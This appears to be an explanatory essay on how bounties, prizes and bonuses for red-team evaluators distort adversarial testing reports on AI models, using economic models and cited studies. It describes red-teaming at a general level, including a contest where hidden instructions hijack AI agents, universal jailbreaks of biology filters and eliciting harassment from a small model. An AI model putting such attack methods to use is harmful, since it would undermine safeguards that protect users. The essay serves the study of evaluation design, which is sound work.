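# Paying Red-Team Evaluators: How Rewards Tied to Results Affect Adversarial Testing Reports

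## What red-team evaluators are paid for and how a report can be distorted

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. The term comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy against a blue team. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term's formal use in the US military to the 1960s, when planners were modeling how the Soviet Union might behave. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for exercises in which skilled hackers try to get into a network.

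Red-teaming has come to have a looser meaning in artificial intelligence. In a typical exercise, testers receive a list of things that a model should not do. They keep writing prompts, changing tactics as they learn how the model responds, until it does one of those things or their time runs out. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gave roughly this description after a workshop in December 2024, where participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices yet. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, also counts analyzing the results, in order to fix the model and test its successors, as a separate step of the exercise.

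A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system to find how it fails. The evaluator is whoever carries out the test and reports on it, whether an employee, contractor or contestant. The sponsor commissions or pays for the test and is often the system's developer. A finding is a failure of the system that the evaluator claims to have produced and that somebody still has to check. A null result is a report that a stated search found no failure.

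Many reports also give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having made the system fail. The judge can be an AI model or even the attacker. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had one AI model launch 22,500 attacks and another score the replies on a ten-point scale, with six or more counting as a success. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked attackers to rate their own success from 0 to 4, and also had a model score the harmlessness of the replies. Even a single contest can yield two rates, depending on what counts as success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) invited people to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material that the agents would read. To score, a contestant had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task and still finish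 the user's. The paper's main results use an easier standard, which requires only the attacker's task.

### Who does the testing, and who pays them

Developers keep red teams on staff, but they also use outside testers for expertise they lack and for added credibility (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). These outsiders include academic groups, individual experts in fields such as medicine or law, and firms that sell red-teaming as a service. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes organizations that apply their own methods to models before release. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has done this for several companies. Governments have also set up testing institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute,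 for example, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports around the release of two products in the summer of 2025.

Other evaluators come from groups that are open to anyone or partly restricted. Ganguli's team recruited 324 crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Contests draw people who want the prize or the ranking. A bounty pays anyone who submits a valid finding, though sponsors often vet participants first. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on its biology safeguards into an ongoing private program that people apply to join. Its top award goes to a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions.

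| Evaluator | Form of payment | Does the sum depend on what the test finds? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Salary, sometimes with a bonus and equity | Salary no; bonus and equity may |
| Contracted firms and experts | Fee or free use of the model, as at OpenAI | OpenAI rules it out; other contracts may differ |
| Nonprofits | Donations, in the case of METR, plus free use of models | No |
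| Government institutes | Public budget | No |
| Bounty hunters | OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Yes |
| Contestants | $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and $8,000 for first place in *The Attacker Moves Second* | Yes |
| Crowdworkers | Ganguli and colleagues paid $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | No |

The right-hand column depends on the definition of an outcome-based reward, which is a payment, penalty, or other gain or loss that depends on what the test finds rather than on the work done. A bounty is a clear example. A crowdworker's flat rate is not outcome-based, since five failed attacks earn as much as five successful ones, but it still rewards finishing the five quickly.

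Bounties, prizes and bonuses are explicit rewards with written conditions and amounts, which a reader of the report can ask to see. Implicit rewards are harder to trace. An outside firm may hope for next year's contract, an employee may own shares that would lose value if the launch slipped, and a researcher may want to be the person who broke a famous model. Early access to a model can also be a reward. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, list among the risks of red-teaming that testers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access can give them an unfair advantage in research or business. A tester who values that advantage has a reason to want to be invited back.

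OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on the results of an outside assessment. This policy rules out explicit rewards for particular results but not implicit ones, because a contractor may still wonder how the company will react to a harsh report. METR has gone further than most evaluators. It takes no money from AI companies, turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. However, it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (the units in which developers meter model use) from the companies, and it needs their permission to test unreleased models. Such a stake is a reason to ask what the evaluator would lose by writing a different report, though it isn't evidence that the report is slanted.

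Hardly anyone has measured how much any of this changes the reports in AI testing. Feffer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, in which the incentives ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. In the experiments that followed, they used AI models as attackers, so they varied the instructions and did not include pay.

### Paying for breaks and paying for passes

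Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks. It has built a filter to stop the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and it wants a red-team report on the filter before launch. It could pay a bounty for each way through the filter that someone finds, hire an outside firm at a fixed fee, or assign the job to its own staff, who get a bonus if the model ships on time.

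The bounty hunter earns money when the filter breaks, while the employee earns money when it holds, or at least when nobody shows in time that it doesn't. Even with the same model and the same six weeks, they have opposite interests at every step from choosing an attack to grading the result. The firm on a fixed fee has no direct stake in the result, but it earns the same for a thorough search as for a thin one, and it would probably like to be hired again. The effect of wanting to be rehired depends on the developer, since one that wants a clean launch will rehire different firms from one that wants its bugs found.

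A report can be distorted in four places, even if nobody lies: what the evaluator searches, what the evaluator writes down, what somebody then withholds, and how severe a finding is said to be.

Bias in the first stage, the search for attacks, is the hardest to detect afterwards, because an attack that nobody tried leaves no trace. A bounty hunter paid per break has an incentive to keep working where breaks are easy to find. An employee with a launch bonus may find it natural to rerun the attacks that the filter was built to stop. Real exercises offer indirect evidence about the bounty hunter's incentive. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six published exercises and found that crowds working under time limits kept to risk areas where success came easily, so harder areas might go entirely untested. The cause was time limits rather than bounties, but both favor quick successes. Prize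 rules also steer effort. A $200 prize for the shortest working prompt leads contestants to shorten prompts, which is useful if the sponsor fears short attacks.

The choice of which kind of harm to test for also affects the main result in a report. In the 2026 experiments, changing the harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Whoever chooses the harm can therefore influence the result nearly as much as the choice of model does. The main runs used one small attacker and five models with openly published weights, so the exact factors may not carry over to other systems, but the effects of the instructions followed the same pattern when the work was repeated with a leading commercial model.

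Payment can also distort which results get recorded. Calculating an attack success rate requires a record of failed attempts as well as successful ones. Ganguli's team released data on all 38,961 attempts, including those that the attackers themselves rated as unsuccessful. A bounty hunter has no duty to report failed attempts and no reason to volunteer them. If the 400th prompt gets through the filter, the developer receives only that prompt and not the other 399, so it learns that the filter can fail but not how often. An evaluator who gains from a pass may instead be tempted to leave out ambiguous replies that a stricter reader might have counted as failures by the model. Sponsors can reduce the opportunity for such omissions by prescribing a report format. OpenAI usually asks its outside red teamers to submit each prompt with the model's reply, the category of the finding, a risk level,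 and notes on how they arrived at that level.

Withholding is a separate problem, in which a record exists but someone keeps it from readers. An evaluator might hold back a second jailbreak until the next bounty round opens, but more often the sponsor decides what to withhold. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, only three made specific examples of harmful behavior public, and only one of those three released its full set of attacks. OpenAI reserves the right to review and approve what its outside assessors publish, citing confidentiality and accuracy. Withholding can be reasonable, because anyone can use a working jailbreak once it is published, a risk that Ahmad and colleagues list among the hazards of red teaming. But outsiders who see a gap in a report usually can't tell whether the missing detail was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

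Severity is the last of the four, and the one on which honest people differ most. Suppose the filter lets through an answer that is accurate but vague, and that a determined reader could have pieced together from a textbook. The hunter calls it critical and the employee calls it low, and each could defend the label in good faith. At OpenAI, outside red teamers assign the risk level, and the company then determines whether its existing policies cover the behavior and whether the example violates them, so both influence the final grade. Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behavior, and report a growing view that employees of a technology company should not decide this alone. Ganguli's team declined to define "harmful" and left the judgment to the crowdworkers. A sponsor can reduce disagreement by fixing the test in advance, as OpenAI does by tying its top biology award to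 a predefined challenge, though it still grants smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion.

### Why a null result is hard to read

A report that evaluators found no way through the filter does not by itself show that the filter works, though the developer would like to read it that way. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and its results are a snapshot of what happened under specific conditions. A single successful jailbreak would show that the filter can fail, however many earlier attempts had failed.

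Failed attempts can support only a limited conclusion about a system's safety. Suppose evaluators make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of working, all 300 would fail only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the 300th power), so the developer has fair grounds to think the true rate is below 1 percent. But if the chance were half a percent, all 300 would still fail about 22 percent of the time, so the test can't rule out that rate. A filter that lets through half a percent of attempts will almost certainly fail against an attacker who automates a thousand of them, because the chance that at least one works is above 99 percent. The test is also less informative than this calculation suggests, because real attackers will look for techniques the evaluators didn't use.

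The developer also may not know how much effort the evaluator made, which pay can influence. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the filter has a serious hole. If the hole exists, a careful search would find it 80 percent of the time and a token search 10 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but the logic doesn't depend on them. If a careful search finds nothing, the probability of a hole drops to about 17 percent. If a token search finds nothing, the probability is still about 47 percent, even though the two reports may be identical.

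Feffer and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiments that a low count of harms in some area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for. A bounty that draws no claims is even harder to interpret. The filter may be strong, or $50,000 may have been too little for the people who could have broken it. Those people may also have been busy, or may have tried for a week and given up without telling anyone, since nobody was paying them to report a failed attempt. The employee with the launch bonus would have reported a null result immediately because that result leads to the bonus.

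## Working out what a payment scheme rewards, with numbers

A sponsor can find out what a payment scheme rewards by going through the evaluator's choices in order and calculating what each one earns. The evaluator decides where to search and then what to report, and then someone decides how much of the report to believe. Economists have models of each step, most of them built with teachers, salespeople, lawyers or benefit claimants in mind. None of the models below is about people who attack AI systems for pay, so they show what a scheme encourages but not how strongly real evaluators respond. The dollar amounts and probabilities in the worked cases are invented for illustration.

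### Where the evaluator searches

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) covers jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of its examples, a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests miss. Pay tied to results may make people work harder, but it also shifts their attention from one task to another.

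Bounty hunters face the same kind of choice. Suppose a hunter can spend each day on either familiar or unfamiliar attacks. Familiar attacks produce a valid finding on 40 percent of days, and each finding is worth $1,000 to the sponsor. Unfamiliar attacks produce a valid finding on only 5 percent of days, but each finding is worth $50,000 because nobody had thought to defend against the attack.

| Average per day (invented figures) | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks |
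|---|---|---|
| Value to the sponsor | $400 | $2,500 |
| Hunter's pay, flat $2,000 bounty | $800 | $100 |
| Hunter's pay, 5 percent of value | $20 | $125 |
| Hunter's pay, $300 base fee plus 5 percent of value | $320 | $425 |

Under the flat bounty, evaluators who want money won't explore. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because familiar attacks succeed eight times as often as unfamiliar ones and so earn eight times as much at any flat rate. The sponsor also loses money, paying $800 a day for findings worth $400. Exploring earns more only when an unfamiliar finding pays more than eight times as much as a familiar one. If the bounty is 5 percent of a finding's value, an unfamiliar finding pays fifty times as much ($2,500 against $50), so exploring earns more.

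Paying by value makes a hunter's income irregular. A hunter who explores for ten days has a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the 10th power) of finding and earning nothing, even though the average for ten days is $1,250. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers dislike this risk and the employer has to compensate them for it. The compensation grows with the square of the commission rate, so doubling the hunter's share from 5 to 10 percent would quadruple it. A base fee is a cheaper way to make the work bearable. At $300 a day, it guarantees $3,000 over the ten days and does not change the $105 advantage of exploring. It also pays people who do nothing, so the sponsor would want evidence of work, such as a log of attempts.

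All this assumes that the sponsor can tell a $50,000 finding from a $1,000 one, and that it wants only findings. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an essential part of the work can't be measured, it can even be best to pay no bonus at all. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. Finishing on time is easy to measure and attention to detail isn't, but a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for speed draws all of the contractor's effort into speed, so the homeowner does best to offer a fixed price. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

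The proof rests on two assumptions that a sponsor should check. The first is that the contractor finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, so even a small bonus for one task draws all the hours to it. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both. For example, a red teamer who needs good notes to improve the next attack might keep them without extra pay. The second assumption is that people do some work without a bonus. The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model enjoys working up to a point, and within that limit will divide the hours as the employer asks. The argument fails for an evaluator who would do nothing for a flat fee.

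The best payment scheme for the developer with six weeks to test its biology filter depends on what the report is for. If the developer wants a list of holes to patch, it loses little by paying only for holes. If it wants to know how often the filter fails, or which areas the evaluators covered, it needs them to pay careful attention to failed attempts and the dull parts of the search, and a bounty draws effort away from both.

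Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. A sponsor could therefore pay a bounty for breaks and have salaried staff map what nobody has tried. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks can't be separated, because a worker can always trade care for speed. Another remedy is to remove a competing reward. An evaluator on a fixed fee may still hope to publish a famous jailbreak, and that hope will influence their search much as a bonus would. Under the model, limits on such outside activities should be tighter where performance in the main job is hard to measure.

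Some evidence from ordinary firms fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies that sold through their own employees in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure what each salesperson sold. The finding doesn't show that companies got better results by arranging sales this way.

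### When a finding reaches the report

Suppose a hunter has coaxed an odd reply out of the filtered model and isn't sure that it counts. Let B be the bounty, c the cost of writing up the finding, t the chance that the sponsor will accept it as valid, and f the penalty for an invalid submission, which might be a loss of standing in the program. On average, submitting earns

tB − (1 − t)f − c

and the hunter submits if this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for f gives the penalty that just deters the submission:

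f = (tB − c) / (1 − t)

If the bounty is $2,000 and a write-up costs the hunter $100, a $375 penalty for rejected reports makes the hunter break even, on average, on a report with a 20 percent chance of acceptance. With no penalty, it pays to submit any report with more than a 5 percent chance, which is the write-up cost divided by the bounty. If an AI model drafts the write-up and the cost falls to $2, that threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

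Deterring every doubtful submission would be a mistake, though. Suppose checking one costs the sponsor $500 and a valid finding earns a $2,000 bounty. If the finding would be worth $50,000 to the sponsor before the bounty, a check pays for itself once the chance of validity passes about 1 percent. If it would be worth $4,500, the chance has to reach 20 percent. The $375 penalty is therefore about right for the smaller finding, but it also deters unlikely submissions of the larger one that would be worth checking. Lowering the penalty for findings labeled severe would solve this, but it would give hunters a reason to label everything severe.

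*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies exaggerated claims of this kind, with applicants for benefits and credit as its main examples. In its model, a false claim earns the payment minus the chance of an audit times the penalty. If a sponsor rechecks one claim in four, the penalty for a wholly invented $2,000 finding must be at least $8,000 to remove the expected profit. Alternatively, the sponsor can fix the penalty at $10,000 and recheck 20 percent of $2,000 claims and 80 percent of any $8,000 claims.

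The model also predicts that applicants will tell the truth when an honest claim pays more than the best available lie, and will otherwise make whichever false claim pays best after allowing for the audits. In a bounty program, inflated findings would then cluster in the one or two severity grades where the payment is high compared with the risk of a recheck, so the sponsor would know where to look for them.

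According to Das and colleagues, raising the penalty or making audits cheaper can only help the party that pays for the audits, but they assume that this party commits to an audit rate in advance. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the auditor decide each time whether a check is worth the effort. The players are two AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that may audit the answers. The paper starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Stronger penalties deter bad answers, but the auditor then catches fewer of them and has less reason to check.

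Applied to a human evaluator and a human checker, Agarwal and colleagues' equations imply that a larger penalty for padding a report reduces checking without increasing honesty. Suppose the evaluator gains $400 by padding a report, and being caught leaves the evaluator $2,000 worse off than a clean verdict would. The checker earns $500 for catching a padded report, spends $100 on each check, and loses $300 for accusing an honest evaluator. At equilibrium, the checker examines 20 percent of reports ($400 divided by $2,000) and half of the reports are honest. Doubling the penalty to $4,000 halves the checking to 10 percent but doesn't change the honest share, which depends only on the checker's own rewards. Agarwal and colleagues add that this equilibrium isn't stable and that training may never reach it, so the exact figures don't matter much. A sponsor that relies on back-checks, in which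 a second party repeats part of a test, should still fix their number beforehand and pay for them whether or not they catch anyone.

So far the evaluator has wanted to report too much. An outside firm that hopes to be hired again may want to report too little. Let L be the business that the firm expects to lose by reporting a true finding, d the chance that somebody discovers the omission, and P the penalty if they do. The firm gains by suppressing the finding when

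L > dP

This is Becker's calculation with lost business in place of the offender's gain. Suppose a harsh report creates a 30 percent chance of losing contracts worth $100,000 in profit, so that L is $30,000. If an omission has a 10 percent chance of being discovered and would cost the firm $200,000, the expected penalty is $20,000, which is less than L, so the firm does better to keep quiet. At a 20 percent chance, the expected penalty rises to $40,000 and the firm does better to report. Any bounty on the finding also belongs on the right-hand side, since the firm gives it up by staying silent. A hunter with no other ties to the sponsor has almost no business to lose, and so has no reason to bury a valid finding permanently.

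Raising the penalty P works only up to a point, because a small firm can't lose more than it owns. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million to outweigh the same $30,000. The remaining options are to change the chance of discovery or the lost business. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, described later, changed both at once.

L can also be negative. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) observe in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* that many incentives come from people trying to influence what the market thinks of their future productivity, without an explicit contract. A testing firm may gain business by publishing a harsh report if other clients see it and are impressed. If only the developer reads the report, the firm's reputation and next contract both depend on the developer.

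Repeated dealings may also discourage an evaluator from distorting reports. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner takes advice from an adviser she knows is biased, and each time the problem recurs, she learns how accurate the last recommendation was. This weakens the adviser's incentive to distort. A developer learns that a red-team report was incomplete only if someone later finds the vulnerability the evaluator left out, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

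### What a reader should infer from a null result

The earlier comparison of a careful search with a token one relied on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let p be the chance of a serious flaw before the test, and s the chance that the test would have found and reported a flaw that was there. After a null result, the chance that a flaw exists is

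p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The formula is easier to follow with an example of 100 similar filters, 30 of which have a serious flaw. If a search catches a flaw 80 percent of the time, it misses 6 of the 30. The reader then sees 76 null results, 70 from sound filters and 6 from flawed ones, so the chance that a given null result comes from a flawed filter is 8 percent. If the search catches a flaw only 20 percent of the time, it misses 24, and the chance is 24 in 94, or 26 percent.

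The chance s is the chance that an evaluator both finds a flaw and reports it. Suppose a firm finds 80 percent of flaws but suppresses three out of every four it finds. Only 20 percent of flaws reach the report, so a null result is exactly as informative as one from the firm that hardly looked. If a reader can't tell whether an evaluator is careful and candid, with s at 80 percent, or poor, with s at 20 percent, and thinks the two equally likely, the reader should use the average, 50 percent. A null result then leaves an 18 percent chance of a flaw.

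The same calculation applies to reports that claim a flaw. Suppose evaluators correctly report 24 of the 30 flawed filters, but also wrongly report a flaw in 10 percent of the 70 sound ones. A claim is then right 24 times out of 31, or 77 percent of the time. If a generous bounty with no penalty for false claims raises that 10 percent to 40 percent, a claim is right only 46 percent of the time. Paying for either result, a break or a pass, therefore makes reports of that result less believable. False reports of breaks are much easier to catch, because the sponsor can run the submitted attack again. No single rerun can confirm a null result, so the reader has to estimate how good the search was. The sponsor could also ask the evaluator to state the chance that a flaw remains and reward accuracy with a scoring rule, a payment formula for forecasts.

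Many readers won't make any of these allowances. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that includes such readers. A sophisticated decision maker understands what an interested party wants and draws conclusions from its silence, while an unsophisticated one learns only what somebody shows them. Hearing from several parties with opposed interests helps the unsophisticated decision maker, since one party may want to reveal what another would rather hide.

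### The strongest case for paying by outcome

The best argument for outcome-based rewards comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), which applied it to courts and governments. A defense lawyer and a prosecutor each argue one side of a case. Neither has the job of finding the truth, but societies rely on the two of them together to bring it out. Beniers and colleagues explain the model step by step.

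Suppose a developer's decision about the filter needs evidence on both sides, and its default plan is a limited release. Evidence of a serious hole would lead the developer to delay, and evidence that the filter is robust would lead it to a full release. If it had strong evidence of both kinds, or no evidence at all, it would keep the limited release.

The next premise is that searching takes effort that the developer can't verify. The developer can see the resulting evidence, but in the model, nobody can prove its content well enough to enforce a contract based on it. Everyone can verify the decision, so pay has to depend on the decision.

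Suppose one investigator is assigned both sides of the question and is paid if the decision moves away from the default. After finding a hole, the investigator has good reason to stop, because finding evidence for the other side would cancel the first finding and forfeit the payment. Paying for the default outcome as well doesn't solve the problem, because an investigator who did no work would collect that money too.

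Two partisans avoid this difficulty. Suppose an attacker earns a fee if the decision moves to delay, a defender earns one if it moves to full release, and each search costs $1,000 in effort and turns up evidence 40 percent of the time. Each side wins when it finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 24 percent of the time (0.4 times 0.6), so a winning fee of about $4,170 covers the cost of its search on average. The developer gets both sides investigated for an average of $2,000, which is no more than the searches cost. This is a real argument for giving evaluators a stake in the result, and it applies even if neither of them cares about the truth.

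Several of the premises fit AI testing badly, but one of these mismatches barely weakens the argument. Sponsors can often confirm a jailbreak by rerunning it, so they can tie pay to the finding itself rather than to the launch decision. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to such contracts and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

A more serious problem is the assumption that nobody forges or conceals evidence. Beniers and colleagues argue that concealment isn't a concern when searching takes effort, because people won't look for something they don't want to show. That may be true of a lawyer choosing which witnesses to trace, but a red teamer who sends a prompt doesn't know in advance whether the filter will hold, and the defender's own tests will sometimes turn up a break the defender would rather not have seen. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik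 (2009) consider an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but holds a different opinion about the facts. They found that the wider the difference, the harder the adviser works to get information and the less of it the adviser reveals. Partisans are therefore better value where the sponsor records every attempt automatically, since they still have a reason to search hard and much less opportunity to hide what they find.

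The attacker can also produce stronger evidence than the defender. An attacker can hand over a prompt that works. The defender can show that a claimed break doesn't reproduce, or that the answer was harmless, but has no comparable proof that the filter is safe. A developer that counts the evidence on each side will therefore tend to underrate the defender when the filter is good. Treating every null result as proof of safety would instead lead the developer to overrate the defender when the filter is flawed.

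Timing can make the arrangement expensive. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods and let evidence turn up in either. If the attacker finds a hole early, the defender can at best restore the default plan, so it will keep searching only if it is also paid for that outcome. Suppose that evidence exists on each side half the time, that a period of searching finds it 80 percent of the time if it exists, and that each period costs $1,000. To keep both sides searching throughout, the developer has to promise each of them $7,500 if the default stands and $15,000 for a win. Each then expects to clear $5,900 after costs. The developer can avoid this by having the attacker go first and writing the defender's contract once the results are in, but then it has to accept either a slower decision or less searching on each side, and it may not like either choice with six weeks to launch.

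Finally, the argument justifies having two opposed partisans inform a decision maker who wants to get the answer right. It doesn't support a launch bonus for the only team that tests the filter, and a bounty alone supplies only the attacker. It also helps little if the developer has already decided to launch, because no evidence would change the decision and neither partisan has a reason to look for any. Such a developer might prefer a single friendly tester, but that can backfire. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) models an expert who reviews a proposal while its proponent works to improve it. It finds that an expert who favors the proposal can make approval less likely when the proponent is easy to motivate and the alternative to approval isn't too attractive. Engineers who expect a lenient test, for example, have less reason to strengthen the filter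 beforehand.

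## Choosing what to reward: success, severity, novelty or coverage

A sponsor who pays for results must first decide what counts as a result. As the earlier calculation showed, a flat bounty for every valid finding keeps evaluators on familiar attacks, because those succeed most often. The sponsor could instead pay more for harmful findings, or for findings unlike earlier ones. It could also pay evaluators to search a list of areas, whether or not they find anything.

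| Measure | What the sponsor gets | How evaluators can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Working attacks that the sponsor can rerun | Submit small variations on one easy attack |
| Severity | More attention to the worst failures | Exaggerate the harm, or aim for whatever the judge scores highly |
| Novelty | Attacks unlike those already on file | Produce odd material that does little harm |
| Coverage | A record of where people looked, including where they found nothing | Make a token attempt in every area |

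### Success, and the rules that come with it

Success is the easiest of these measures to check, but a contest also needs a way to rank those who succeed, and contestants will tailor their entries to whatever rule the organizers choose. In the contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which had 40 challenges and more than 500 participants, a successful entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in it. The shortest successful prompt on a challenge also earned a $200 prize, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one. The seven highest scorers won a further $8,000, $3,500, $1,500, $600, $400, $350 and $250.

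The points and the $200 prizes encourage contestants to spend their time differently. A contestant who cuts a working prompt from 300 tokens to 100 gains 200 points, while breaking another challenge with a 300-token prompt earns 4,700. If the ranking adds up scores across challenges, it mainly rewards breaking as many as possible, and prompt length matters only between contestants who have broken the same number. The $200 prizes reward contestants for staying on a challenge that somebody has already broken.

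The organizers penalized length to keep contestants iterating and looking for innovative solutions, but the rule also discourages attacks that need a long build-up. In their 2026 review of red-teaming exercises, Feffer and colleagues found a harsher rule in one competition, which gave no points to attacks that took more than a set number of conversational turns, however dangerous they were.

Prize rules may also affect the attack success rate. The contest's rates are the share of all submissions that succeeded, so a contestant who keeps trimming a working prompt adds another entry each time. Oddly, on one model, 28.8 percent of entries succeeded with no defense and 43.7 percent succeeded against a defense that marks the text the agent should trust. Contestants didn't know which challenges had a defense. The paper warns that beginners and people who spam submissions may account for most entries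 in an open contest, so the higher rate doesn't show that the defense made the model weaker. Nobody ran the contest under a different prize rule, so the rule's effect on these rates is unknown.

Flat pay for success also draws effort toward the harms that are easiest to elicit from the model. In the attacks Feffer and colleagues simulated, about 20 percent succeeded when the instructions named psychological harm, compared with about 13 percent for physical harm. At those rates, an evaluator paid per success would earn about 50 percent more by targeting psychological rather than physical harm, even though physical harm includes biological weapons.

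### Paying more for worse failures

A sponsor can counter this pull by paying more for severe findings, but then someone has to grade their severity. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter describe how this might be organized. They wrote the brief for ZEW, a German economics institute, in April 2024, just after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. The Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk but left the details to later codes and standards.

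Under one proposal, a red teamer's reward rises with both the harm and the novelty of a finding. Separate "validators" check that the attack falls within an agreed use of the model, decide whether the model's reply is unwanted, and grade its severity. An independent organizer recruits both groups and runs the test, and the developer pays for it.

It is more important for someone other than the evaluator to grade findings when pay depends on the grade. An evaluator who grades their own findings and earns more for severe ones could raise their pay by overstating severity. Ganguli's crowdworkers rated their own attacks, but they earned a flat rate, so higher ratings did not increase their pay.

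Rehse and colleagues also argue that charging the developer for rewards gives it a reason to test its model thoroughly beforehand, because it pays fewer rewards if the model has fewer flaws. This holds if the red teamers' skill and effort stay the same. But the developer would also pay less if the organizer recruited weaker red teamers, so the argument depends on keeping the developer out of recruitment.

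The brief also suggests that the purpose of testing should be to establish how difficult unwanted behavior is to produce, measured roughly by the money or skill required. This would make a null result easier to interpret, though, as with any unclaimed bounty, it would still matter whether capable people had tried.

Severity grades can be wrong even when the grader is independent. An automated grader will have quirks, and evaluators who see their scores will learn them. An alarming but scientifically wrong answer might score higher than a dull but accurate one. Experts would catch the difference more often, but they cost more and take longer, which matters to a developer six weeks from launch.

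### Two experiments on paying for novelty

The brief offered no evidence that a novelty reward would work. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tested this in two online experiments, in April and July 2025, reported in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 521 people for the first experiment and 554 for the second through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies.

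Participants held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. They had to work out for themselves what to write. An OpenAI moderation tool scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1. Another program converted the reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The novelty score was the distance between the new reply's embedding and that of the most similar earlier reply. After a run of replies about politics, for example, a reply about sports would score high.

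The researchers assigned people at random to a control group, which saw only the harassment score, or a novelty group, which saw both. Everyone received a fixed reward plus a bonus:

Control group: pay = fixed reward + bonus × harassment score

Novelty group: pay = fixed reward + bonus × harassment score × novelty score

In the first experiment, the novelty score ranged from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could earn at most as much as the control group for an equally harassing reply. That might have discouraged people, so the researchers changed the range to 1 to 2 in the second experiment. The novelty group then earned at least as much as the control group for the same reply.

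The change of scale also altered the weight of novelty relative to harassment. If the second scale simply adds one to the first, a reply with a harassment score of 0.6 on the first scores 1.6 on the second.

| Share of the bonus earned | Low novelty (0.2) | Higher novelty (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novelty group, first experiment | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Novelty group, second experiment | 0.72 | 0.84 |

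Being more original doubles the bonus in the first experiment but raises it by only 17 percent in the second, where someone could still earn a good bonus while ignoring novelty. The experiments therefore differ in both the level of pay and the strength of the incentive to explore.

Rehse and colleagues compared the groups on novelty-weighted harassment, the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score. For each participant, they averaged the scores of the best reply from each chat. They had predicted that the novelty group would do better, since its bonus depended on this product, but it did not in either experiment. When they tested the opposite hypothesis, the control group did better in both the first experiment (p = 0.025) and the second (p = 0.037).

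Those are one-sided tests in a direction the researchers had not predicted, and a two-sided test would roughly double both figures. The draft also omits the size of the gaps. Still, the two experiments agree, which is fairly good evidence that this bonus didn't help and weaker evidence that it did harm.

The novelty group did worse because its replies were significantly less harassing, while its best replies were only slightly more novel, a difference that could be due to chance. Rehse and colleagues call this a "backfiring effect." They believe that many participants already found it hard to get a harassing reply, and that pursuing novelty as well made the task harder. Laziness is a less likely explanation, because the groups didn't differ significantly in how many messages they sent or how much text they produced, and the control group still did better when novelty paid extra.

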